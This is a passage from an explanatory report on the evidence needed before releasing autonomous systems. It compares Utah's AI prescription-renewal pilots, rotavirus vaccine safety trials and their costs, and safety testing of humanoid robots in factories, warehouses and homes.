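The companies pay for the reviews, and the cost is modest. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor. If each review of a Nolla prescription cost that much, reviews for the first 500 patients would cost the company about $23,000. Reading a file should take less time than a visit, so the actual cost is probably lower.

Full review would still ruin Nolla's business model. At $39 a review, having two physicians check a prescription in the first stage costs $78, or nearly 16 months of subscription fees at the starting price of $4.99 a month. Reviewing only a 10% sample cuts the average cost to $3.90 per prescription. The company has a strong financial reason to leave the first stage quickly, and it also employs the physicians whose agreement it needs.

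Patients pay part of the cost of Doctronic's pilot. Medical Economics (2026) reports a fee of $4 per renewal, which the company says covers identity checks and medical records. In the proposal attached to its agreement, Doctronic had promised that patients would pay nothing for identity checks. If the system does not clear a patient's request, the patient can have a free video visit.

Both companies remain liable to patients. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids terms of service that disclaim responsibility for medical harm. Companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves. Doctronic has also agreed to protect the state office and the licensing division from claims arising from its work.

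The physicians' position is less clear. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and the state says their licensing standards are "untouched". But in Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division gives up its power to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the system handled. The patient can still sue, but once physicians check only a sample of renewals, the physician named on an unchecked renewal has less at stake than a doctor who wrote it personally.

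### The dispute over Doctronic

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board complained that it learned of the agreement only after the fact (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) describes the programme as the first in the country to authorise autonomous AI renewals.

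The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician was approving every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about the renewals that would come later, without a physician's oversight.

The early results are encouraging. According to data Utah showed the board, physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another. The system tended to be too cautious, and its disagreements with physicians generally involved mild risks. The company reported these figures, and the state has commissioned an independent check. The figures also come from a phase in which physicians could stop a bad renewal, so they cannot show whether patients fare as well without that protection.

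A board working group now reviews proposals with the state office. The board protested after the launch, but Nolla's pilot went through more outside review before it began.

### A fixed distance or a gradual release

California's minimum is easy to understand and the same for every company with the same class of vehicle. But a company with an excellent test record has to drive as far as one with a mediocre record. The DMV must separately make the difficult judgement of whether a company's record is good enough, under a standard that nobody has defined.

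Utah ties each step to performance, and steps can be reversed. The company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. This makes better use of a small number of trials, but it depends on officials reading the reports and being willing to hold a company back.

California could not just copy Utah's approach. A car can't wait for someone to approve each turn the way a physician approves a prescription, so tests eventually have to run without a safety driver. People on the street also haven't agreed to take part, whereas Nolla's patients enrol and consent. Both differences are reasons to ask for stronger evidence from cars than from an acne service.

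Once physicians check only a sample, new problems can take a while to detect. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes 1% of them harmful in a way that patients don't notice. The monthly sample of 100 would miss the problem 37% of the time. The chance of catching at least one harmful prescription would reach 95% after about three months, and by then about 30 patients would have received one. That delay is tolerable for acne cream, but the sample should be much larger for blood thinners.

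Neither state's numbers tie the size of a service to the length of its record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has treated 500 patients without an error has about a 5% chance of treating the next 10,000 without one. A regulator could instead let a company double its total trials each time it completes a stage without serious trouble. Starting from 50,000 miles, a car company would need 13 doublings to pass the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. Any company with a sizable fleet would finish the early stages quickly, and a dangerous fault would be found while relatively few people were exposed to it.

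## Drug and vaccine trials: sample sizes, costs and sponsors

Drug regulators used staged release long before Utah tried it with prescribing software. In the United States, a company must test a new medicine in three phases of human trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. FDA's *Step 3* gives the typical size of each phase.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on | Rarest harm likely to appear |
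|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safe dose, immediate side effects | 20–100 | Several months | 70% | 1 in 33 |
| 2: side effects, early signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | 1 in 100 |
| 3: proof of benefit, most of the safety data | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three to a large trial in each phase (300 people for phase 2), assuming that everyone takes the new drug. Usually many participants get a placebo or an older drug instead. If only half of 3,000 people take the new drug, the trial will probably reveal a harm that affects 1 patient in 500. A fatal reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has an 86% chance of not occurring among those 1,500 people, but would kill about 100 of a million later patients.

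Rare harms tend to appear after approval, when far more people take the drug. Companies and regulators look for them in a fourth phase, typically by monitoring several thousand patients.

### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children, and before vaccination it put about 55,000 American children in hospital every year. In August 1998 the FDA licensed the first rotavirus vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield. Some vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Doctors can usually push the bowel back with an enema of air or fluid, but some infants need surgery.

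There had been a hint of this in the trials. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that 5 of 10,054 infants who received RotaShield or a similar candidate vaccine had the obstruction, compared with 1 of 4,633 on placebo. The rate was more than twice as high with a vaccine, but even if the vaccines did not raise the risk, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger, vaccinated group 39% of the time. Wyeth listed the obstruction as a possible side effect, and the vaccine went on sale.

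In July 1999, CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* reported 15 known cases among vaccinated infants as of July 7. CDC recommended suspending the vaccine and began two investigations, which found one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine, RotaShield, that October.

Only about 7,000 infants received RotaShield itself before it was licensed. At a rate of one extra case per 10,000 infants, there was an even chance that the vaccine caused no bowel obstructions among them.

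### Why the next trials needed 60,000 infants

Merck and GlaxoSmithKline were developing rival vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix. If either vaccine, like RotaShield, caused one extra bowel obstruction per 10,000 infants, 30,000 infants would have to receive it to give a 95% chance of at least one extra case, by the rule of three. An equally large placebo group would bring the total to 60,000.

That is enough for an extra case to occur, but not to recognise it, because infants also get this obstruction without a vaccine. Merck planned for 50 natural cases per 100,000 infants a year and counted 102 days of risk per infant, spread over three doses. Each group of 30,000 would have about four natural cases. A vaccine like RotaShield would raise the count in the vaccine group to about seven, but chance alone would put seven or more of the 11 cases in that group 27% of the time.

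Write b for the natural risk per infant during the trial and d for the extra risk from the vaccine. The number of infants needed in each group, for 95% confidence and 80% power, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (2b + d) / d²

With b at 1.4 per 10,000 and d at 1 per 10,000, this comes to about 300,000 infants in each group, or 600,000 altogether.

A trial a tenth of that size could still work because most of RotaShield's cases had occurred within a week of a dose, so the investigators knew when to look. Among 35,000 vaccinated infants, about one natural case would fall in the week after any of the three doses. A vaccine like RotaShield would cause three to seven extra cases, most of them in those weeks.

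### RotaTeq: a board that checked after every case

*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck ran its trial at more than 500 sites in 11 countries over four years. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose. A committee that did not know which group the infant was in decided whether each suspected obstruction was real. A separate safety board then learned the infant's group and could recommend stopping the trial.

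The board compared the two groups after every confirmed case to check for a statistically significant excess among vaccinated infants. Six cases in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group would have met that threshold. A stricter rule applied in the week after each dose, when three cases in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group would have been enough.

Checking results this often increases the risk of a false alarm. A developer that repeats a test until its agent passes exploits the same effect, but Merck's repeated checks helped protect the infants because each check was another chance to stop the trial. In simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of being halted by mistake. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% or 91% chance of being caught, depending on which CDC study the pattern came from.

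To succeed, the trial also had to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine raised the risk no more than tenfold. This was demanding with so few cases. If eight infants had the obstruction, the trial would pass with four in each group but fail with five in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group. Only four cases would be expected in a trial half as large, and it would fail even with two in each group.

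Merck planned to enrol 60,000 infants, then add 10,000 at a time if the result was unclear, up to 100,000. It needed one extra group. Heyse and colleagues, most of whom worked at Merck, estimate that a trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000 infants. But with the flexible design, Merck could not know in advance when the trial would end or what it would cost, which made it harder to decide when to invest in a factory.

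### Rotarix: a safety limit that moved

GSK tested its rotavirus vaccine, Rotarix, in Finland and 11 Latin American countries, according to the *Statistical Review and Evaluation* that Kou (2008) wrote for FDA. The company expected 3 in every 100,000 infants to develop intussusception, a bowel obstruction, during the observation period without the vaccine. At that rate, 60,000 infants would be enough to rule out more than 2 extra cases per 10,000.

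The assumed figure was about ten times too low. By May 2004 the two groups combined had 14 cases, and with that many natural cases even a harmless vaccine could not meet the limit. GSK raised the limit to 6 extra cases per 10,000 while the trial was still running.

The criterion for success changed midway through the trial, which would normally be a serious flaw, but GSK did not know which infants had received the vaccine, and an independent committee approved the change. FDA was not consulted because the trial took place outside its jurisdiction, but Kou accepted the new criterion after checking the procedure. The upper limit turned out to be 2.6 per 10,000, much closer to the old criterion than to the new one.

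| | RotaTeq | Rotarix |
|---|---|---|
| Infants given vaccine / placebo | 34,035 / 34,003 | 31,673 / 31,552 |
| Days observed after each dose | 42 | 31 |
| Obstructions, vaccine / placebo | 6 / 5 | 7 / 7 |
| Relative risk (95% limits) | 1.6 (0.4–6.4) | 1.0 (0.36–2.72) |
| Extra cases per 100,000 infants, found after approval | 1.5 | 5.3 |

The RotaTeq counts come from *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006), which also reports that the vaccine cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for the targeted rotavirus types by 94.5%. The Rotarix counts come from Kou. GSK had counted six cases in the vaccine group, leaving out a child who fell ill within the 31 days but was diagnosed just after that period.

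Neither total rules out one extra case per 10,000, the rate that led to RotaShield's withdrawal. For RotaTeq, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 2 per 10,000. The results are reassuring mainly because cases did not cluster soon after vaccination, so a vaccine that caused the same number of obstructions at random times over six weeks could have passed.

### What half a million infants revealed

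RotaTeq and Rotarix both cause the obstruction, though much less often than RotaShield. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) covers 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq and finds about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000. For Rotarix, Contemporary Pediatrics' *Monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk* cites another study's estimate of 5.3 per 100,000.

At those rates, RotaTeq would have caused about half a case in Merck's trial and Rotarix fewer than two in GSK's. A randomised trial would need about 2.5 million infants in each group to detect RotaTeq's risk, even if investigators counted only cases in the three weeks after the first dose. The two groups together would outnumber the babies born in the United States in a year.

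Researchers needed no placebo group because they compared vaccinated infants with themselves at different times. If the vaccine is harmless, obstructions should be no more common just after a dose than a few weeks later, after adjusting for age. This method requires good medical records and a vaccine already in wide use. It works much better for harms that appear soon after a dose than for those that take years to develop.

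India chose a smaller trial and a closely watched rollout. Its own vaccine, Rotavac, had been tested for safety in a single trial of 6,800 infants, according to *Intussusception after Rotavirus Vaccine Introduction in India*. After India introduced the vaccine in 2016, researchers monitored 27 hospitals for three years and found no significant increase in bowel obstructions. In the week after the first dose, the estimated risk was slightly below normal, but a threefold increase was still possible.

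The smaller trial is easier to defend in India because rotavirus kills so many children there. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* puts rotavirus deaths at 215,000 a year worldwide, about a fifth of them in India. India has roughly 25 million births a year, so that is 17 deaths per 10,000 children. A vaccine that prevented half of these deaths would save eight or nine lives for every bowel obstruction it caused, even if it were as risky as RotaShield.

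### What the evidence costs

Companies rarely disclose what they pay for trials, so researchers estimate it with software that contractors use to price their bids. For the 59 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016, the median *pivotal trial*, which supplies the main evidence for approval, cost $19 million. Half of the trials cost between $12 million and $33 million. These estimates leave out the cost of the drug and of the company's own work designing and supervising the trial.

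The number of patients has the largest effect on a trial's cost. The cheapest trial enrolled four people with a rare metabolic disorder and cost about $2 million. The most expensive cost $347 million and had to show that a heart failure drug was at least as good as an established one. The median cost was about $41,000 per patient. At that rate, Merck's trial would have cost $2.9 billion, but its actual cost was surely much lower, because healthy infants need only a few short visits and some phone calls.

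Many drugs need more than one pivotal trial. Across 101 drugs approved between 2015 and 2017, the median cost of pivotal trials was $48 million per drug. By FDA's figures, three to four drugs enter phase 3 for each one that gets through it. If the failed drugs cost as much to test as the successful ones, a company spends about $175 million on pivotal trials per success.

Estimates of the total cost of developing a drug are far higher and differ widely. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) used confidential data from ten companies on 106 drugs and estimated $2.6 billion per approval. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used public accounts for 63 drugs, many from smaller companies, and estimated a median of about $1 billion and a mean of $1.3 billion.

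A RAND team led by Andrew Mulcahy published a newer estimate in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025). For 38 drugs approved in 2019, the median development cost was $708 million and the mean was $1.3 billion. Excluding two drugs lowered the mean to $950 million. The median is a better guide to a typical drug, but a company that cannot predict which drugs will be expensive has to budget for the mean.

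All three estimates include failed drugs and the *cost of capital*, the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. DiMasi and colleagues set this return at 10.5% a year, so $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million. The cost of capital makes up about 45% of their total. Critics object that companies never actually pay this amount, and outsiders cannot check the confidential data behind the rest. But investors do give up other uses of their money, so delay has a real cost even if 10.5% is too high, and it can make a trial expensive when spending per patient is low.

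### Who pays

The company developing the drug, called the *sponsor*, usually pays for the trials. In return it can sell the drug without competition for a time. A US patent lasts 20 years from the application, and the FDA separately protects most new chemical drugs from generic copies for at least five years and biological drugs for twelve. Patents keep running during the trials, so a longer trial can shorten the period of exclusive sales, although US law restores some of the lost time.

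Sponsors also help fund the FDA. An application with clinical data carries a fee of more than $4 million, and industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's budget for human drugs. The fees pay for more reviewers and faster decisions, but they make the agency depend on the companies it regulates.

Governments pay for much of the early research and some of the later safety work. Merck ran a follow-up of about 44,000 infants who received RotaTeq, and FDA and CDC sponsored another of about 90,000. FDA also funded the 2014 study of the vaccine. Public funding is especially useful for this later work because a company with an approved product has little to gain from discovering a new side effect.

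Patients, insurers and taxpayers repay the sponsor through drug prices. *Association Between US Drug Price and Measures of Efficacy for Oncology Drugs* finds a median price of $196,000 a year for cancer drugs approved from 2015 to 2020. The pivotal trials for a typical new cancer drug cost about $45 million, equal to a year of treatment for 230 patients at that price. The price also has to cover failures and manufacturing, but sponsors can charge as much as buyers will pay, so cheaper trials would not necessarily make drugs cheaper.

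The United States also spreads the cost of vaccine injuries. Buyers pay a tax of 75 cents on each dose of rotavirus vaccine, and the money goes into a fund that compensates injured children. Families do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

### Studies promised for after approval

The FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but the sponsor must later confirm that patients do better. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* examines 32 of these accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2018. The median number of patients was 164 in the trials before approval and 520 in the confirmatory trials. The FDA had not yet converted 41% of the approvals into regular ones, though some were recent.

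If none of 164 patients suffers a serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be almost 2%, which makes the later trials important. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that the trials for 35 of those approvals had missed their original completion dates.

Other promised studies have a similar record. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA required or sponsors agreed to in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, a fifth had not started and just over half were complete.

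Once a drug is on sale, the sponsor earns money whether or not the study finishes, and a bad result could end those earnings. Patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they may get a placebo. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023.

A law passed in December 2022 lets FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires sponsors to report progress about every six months and gives FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the sponsor does not pursue it diligently. Requiring an early start is probably the most useful change, because a sponsor has the strongest reason to recruit patients while it is still waiting for permission to sell.

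### Are regulators too cautious?

A regulator can make a mistake by approving a harmful or useless drug, or by keeping a good one from patients. If an approved vaccine injures a child, the parents may know the cause and can complain, but a child who catches rotavirus because a vaccine is delayed looks like any other sick child. Economists have long argued that regulators therefore worry too much about approving bad drugs.

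Sam Peltzman made an influential version of this argument in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He studied a 1962 US law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs fell by more than half, and he found little sign that the new drugs were better. He estimated that consumers lost as much as they would have from a 5–10% tax on drugs. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before the law and was falling in other countries too. The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of how many useful ones patients lost.

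*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how strong the evidence for a new drug should be for different diseases. It chooses the trial size and standard of evidence that minimise the total expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The FDA's usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best standard would raise that chance to about 25%. For prostate cancer, it would lower it to a little over 1%.

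If half of 100 drugs work and each is tested in a trial with 80% power, a 2.5% limit on false positives would lead the FDA to approve about one useless drug and reject ten effective ones. Raising the limit to 25% without changing the trials would lead it to approve about 11 more useless drugs and nine more effective ones. That might be good for dying patients with no other treatment but terrible for healthy infants.

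But the calculation assumes that the evidence would stay the same under a lower standard. If weak evidence were enough for approval, sponsors would have less reason to pay for strong evidence, and the record of confirmatory trials suggests that regulators would struggle to get it later. Patients might then take ineffective drugs for years, as they did with Makena.

The FDA's caution also affects how it measures risk. Kou explains that the agency prefers relative risk because counting extra cases per 10,000 tends to make rare harms look small. Relative risk guards against complacency about a vaccine given to millions of healthy children, but it is less helpful to a parent, who needs to know the actual chance of harm with and without the vaccine.

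By that measure, withdrawing RotaShield appears to have been harmful. If three million American infants a year had received it, it would have caused 300 to 600 obstructions a year. If it had worked as well as its successors, it would have prevented roughly 34,000 hospital admissions a year. The next vaccine did not arrive until 2006, and according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*, the withdrawal delayed efforts against rotavirus worldwide.

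CDC had reason to stop recommending the vaccine, since American doctors could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving fluids, and the obstruction struck infants who would normally have been at low risk. Keeping the vaccine might also have damaged confidence in other childhood vaccines, a harm that no one can estimate well. The case for keeping it was much stronger in poor countries, where rotavirus was often fatal.

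The argument returned in January 2026, when the US health department removed rotavirus vaccination from the routine schedule and left the choice to parents and doctors. Yale researchers projected that if vaccination fell by half, there would be about 22 fewer obstructions but more than 114,000 rotavirus hospitalisations (CIDRAP's *Lower rotavirus vaccine uptake could trigger resurgence in severe childhood illness*). In March, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the department's schedule changes (Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026)). President Trump later ordered CDC to align with an assessment that calls for fewer childhood vaccines (CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*).

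### Where the comparison with agents fails

Merck's vaccine stayed the same after its trial, so doses given years apart could all count as evidence about one product. Manufacturers have to show this consistency, and GSK ran a separate trial to check it across batches of Rotarix. But developers revise agents so often that few versions would last long enough to collect half a million trials.

Drug trials also have a better benchmark. Merck randomly assigned infants to vaccine or placebo, so the two groups faced the same background risk, even though Merck could not predict it exactly. Waymo has to estimate its human benchmark, and driving more miles does not correct a wrong estimate. A company testing an email agent could copy Merck by randomly assigning tasks to the agent or to a clerk. A car company could assign trips the same way, but serious crashes are so rare that it would need an enormous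 number of trips.

Parents agreed to enroll their children in Merck's trial, and FDA's advisers had asked the company to explain the risk of obstruction more fully in the consent form. The vaccine's risk also fell mainly on the child it was meant to protect, whereas an agent can harm bystanders who neither agreed to the test nor benefit from it.

Agents have a large advantage over drugs and vaccines because developers can often repair them. Wyeth could not remove the fault from RotaShield, and American children waited more than six years for another rotavirus vaccine. A developer may be able to correct an agent in days, so a fault discovered after release can be much less serious in an agent than in a vaccine, provided that the harm is mild and someone notices it early.

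## Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Most factory robots are large, fast machines that employers fence off from workers, as O'Brien (2026) explains in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*. If nobody can get near the robot, a software error may ruin some parts but won't injure anyone, so the employer doesn't need to know how rare such errors are.

Several companies are developing *humanoids*, robots with arms and usually legs that can work in places built for people. The cautious plan is to run them behind barriers first, then beside trained workers, and finally in homes. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has followed this plan and is preparing for the second step. The Norwegian-American company 1X is already selling a robot to households, with remote human operators to control it.

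### Figure's robots at BMW

The California company Figure ran two robots for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). The two robots placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the pair loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running time.

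Each cycle used three parts, so Figure's robots completed about 30,000 cycles, or one every two and a half minutes. The target was 84 seconds per cycle, though the robots may have spent some of the extra time waiting for the line. Figure also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. It published these targets but not the results.

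BMW Group (2026) concluded that humanoids can do precise work safely in real production. Even if nobody was hurt in the trial's 1,250 hours, the injury rate could still be as high as about 1 per 400 hours, by the rule of three. American factory workers have roughly one recordable injury per 70,000 hours of work, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

In June 2026 BMW announced that the next model, Figure 03, would start sorting parts at the plant. A *learned policy*, a program trained on data to turn camera images into movements, controls the robot (*Figure's F.03 Arrives at BMW*). The robot, its software and its task are all new, so Figure 02's record is weak evidence about Figure 03's safety.

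### Agility's Digit in warehouses

Agility's robot, Digit, moves plastic bins called totes at a GXO Logistics warehouse in Georgia. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates the pilot to late 2023 and the commercial contract to June 2024. Digit has since moved more than 100,000 totes. At the 98% accuracy Agility reports, it would have mishandled about 2,000 of them, plenty for studying everyday errors.

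Agility Robotics' humanoid robot, Digit, has logged more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, according to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. The number of robots that did this work is less clear. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) notes that one customer, Schaeffler, counts three Digits in its plants while Agility counts eight. Nobody publishes how often a person has to help the robots.

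If no injuries occurred in those 65,000 hours, the upper limit on the injury rate would be about 1 per 22,000 hours, still three times the rate for factory workers. But every Digit deployed so far has worked behind barriers, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. Those hours therefore show very little about how safe Digit would be next to people.

Agility had trouble even with stopping the robot. It added an external safety controller to an early version, but the robot would fall if communication failed, which created a new danger. Later versions have an onboard safety computer that can intervene when the main computer makes a bad decision. Agility still didn't think this was enough to protect people nearby, so it kept the barriers.

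The barriers take up a lot of room. Agility's Daniel Diez objected that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed a 10-by-20 enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes the company's answer, Digit 5, which detects people and stops or sits down to avoid hitting them. The article also says that legged robots are less predictable than wheeled ones and more dangerous near people.

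Agility has built about ten Digit 5 humanoid robots and plans to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027. GXO will add Digits at two more warehouses and switch them to the Digit 5 once it is on sale (Koetsier, *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More*, 2026). GXO has also agreed to take up to 1,000 robots from Agility's rival Apptronik over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

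### 1X's NEO in homes

1X charges $20,000 for its home robot, NEO, or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in the Polish article *They Recorded a Video About the Robot's Hands*, expected it to reach American homes at the end of 2026. NEO can't yet do all its work alone, so operators wearing virtual-reality headsets control it remotely, according to *Humanoids Have Finally Come to Apartments, but With One Awkward Catch* (2026) in the Russian magazine Computerra. Its hands have touch sensors and control how hard they grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that good hardware doesn't make NEO reliable at chores.

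When an operator uses NEO to load a dishwasher, 1X learns how the motors and hands hold up and gets an example for training the software. The company learns little about how often NEO would hurt someone when acting alone, much as Tesla learns little about the safety of driverless cars from supervised miles.

If NEO acted alone, evidence would accumulate quickly. A thousand robots working two hours a day would log 730,000 hours in a year, 11 times Digit's total. But an employer can train its workers and keep visitors out, whereas a home may contain toddlers, pets and guests who have never seen the robot. Agility argues that robots will need much better safety technology and stronger evidence before they enter homes. The argument is sound, although Agility has an interest in making it because it sells industrial robots.

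### Why a physical trial is expensive

Suppose a robot takes one minute to move some objects, and an assistant takes another minute to put them back. To show that the robot drops something in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, the developer needs 3,000 runs without a drop, which takes 100 hours. Agility plans to charge about $8,500 a month for a Digit 5, or $53 an hour if the robot works 160 hours a month. If the assistant is paid $25 an hour, the test costs about $7,800.

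For a harm that should happen less than once in 100,000 runs, the same test takes 10,000 hours and costs $780,000. One robot working 40 hours a week would need about five years. Ten robots would finish in six months at the same cost.

This estimate leaves out repairs. At BMW, Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. A fall can break a robot, and Agility plans to sell its Digit 5 for about $200,000. A developer that changes the hardware after a breakage also has to ask whether the earlier runs still count.

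Developers cannot speed up physical trials, because a dropped cup takes the same time to fall in every trial. Simulations can run faster, but they have to reproduce friction, soft materials and the way objects slip in a robot's fingers.

A working factory makes trials cheaper because the production line sets up each new run. BMW's line brought new parts for every cycle, and the work had some value to BMW. Runs also accumulate quickly. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a PIABOT robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error. By the rule of three, its error rate is below about 1 in 760, so three errors in the next eight hours would still be plausible.

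### Stopping a test early

Researchers who train robot policies seldom run close to 2,283 trials. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), David Snyder and colleagues describe 10 or 50 trials as typical of what researchers can run when comparing two policies. A policy that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials could have a true success rate from 44% to 97%.

A *sequential test*, such as the one used in Merck's RotaTeq trial, can stop early because its stopping rule is set in advance and accounts for repeated looks at the data.

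Suppose an engineer tries an old and a new policy on the same series of scenes and counts only the rounds in which exactly one succeeds. The better policy wins three-quarters of these rounds, but the engineer doesn't know which policy that is. If the engineer picks the policy with more wins after 11 counted rounds, the choice is right about 96.5% of the time. Stopping as soon as one policy is three wins ahead is about as accurate and takes an average of only 5.6 counted rounds.

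That simple rule always picks a winner, even if the policies are equally good. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that also limits the chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods. A later paper, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), by Apurva Badithela and colleagues, combines many simulated runs with fewer real ones, which reduces the number of real runs needed by 20–25%.

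These savings help most when failures are common. With a sequential test, testers can reject a bad robot after a few runs, but approving a good one still takes at least as many runs as the rule of three requires.

### How safety standards avoid the count

Industrial standards put most of their demands on *safety functions*, the parts of a machine that prevent injuries, such as an emergency stop or a switch that halts a robot when someone opens its gate. A common requirement, Performance Level d in ISO 13849, is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

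| Clean record | Hours | Failure rate it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 | 1 in 420 hours |
| Digit at all sites | 65,000 | 1 in 22,000 hours |
| Needed for Performance Level d | 3 million | 1 in 1 million hours |

One robot running nonstop would need more than 340 years to reach three million hours. Even then, ordinary operation would reveal little about whether the emergency stop works, because nobody notices a broken stop circuit until someone presses the button.

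Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the parts. Suppose a manufacturer tests 100 relays and 10 fail dangerously within a million operations, a rate of about one dangerous failure per 10 million operations. If the robot uses the relay once an hour, the relay should fail dangerously about once in 10 million hours. The manufacturer can switch a relay every second, so it can run a million operations, or 114 years of the robot's use, in 12 days.

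Fitting two separate circuits that can each stop the robot can reduce the risk further, because both have to fail before someone is in danger. Suppose each circuit fails once in 100,000 hours, and the robot checks both every day and does not run if either is broken. If the failures were independent, both circuits would fail on the same day about once in 400 million hours. But if 2% of failures disable both circuits at once, for example because of a power surge, the rate is about one in 5 million hours. That still meets the requirement, but the rate depends almost entirely on the share of failures that disable both circuits.

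This method lets companies get approval for failure rates too low to confirm in a practical trial. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* describes a system that replaces physical fences and is certified at 1.73 dangerous failures per 10 million hours. Confirming that rate by trial would take 17 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 2,000 years with one unit.

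### Why the method fails for a learned policy

An emergency stop has one function and few parts, which mostly wear out at rates manufacturers can measure. A learned policy instead fails when it meets a situation it handles badly, and nobody has a complete list of those situations. A second copy would make the same mistake, and retraining could replace one set of mistakes with another.

If a robot works behind a fence and stops when someone opens the gate, engineers can leave its policy out of the safety argument, however strangely the policy behaves.

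Removing the fence brings back some of the need for large numbers of trials, because Digit 5 then has to recognise people, and it uses AI to do so. If someone steps into its path once an hour, the detector must miss fewer than one in a million people to keep dangerous failures below one in a million hours. Showing this would take three million test encounters without a miss. Agility could use recorded video for many of them, if the recordings represent what the robot will meet at work. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for this function, says it and Agility will check the software and AI components against safety standards before an outside body certifies them.

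If an emergency stop cuts the power to a robot that balances on two legs, the robot falls over, possibly onto someone. Digit's emergency stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest safely, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The motors and some of the control software therefore have to keep working during the emergency.

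Existing standards don't settle how to prove that such a robot is safe. An international group that includes Agility is writing a new one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance. It was still unfinished when Agility described the work shortly before unveiling Digit 5 in September 2026. Because it is for industrial robots, it would not by itself settle what the maker of a home robot like NEO has to prove.

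A reliable stop would also be less useful in a home. A robot that leaves medicine within a child's reach or puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove uses no dangerous force and hits nobody, so a collision detector would not stop it.

### Who pays at each stage

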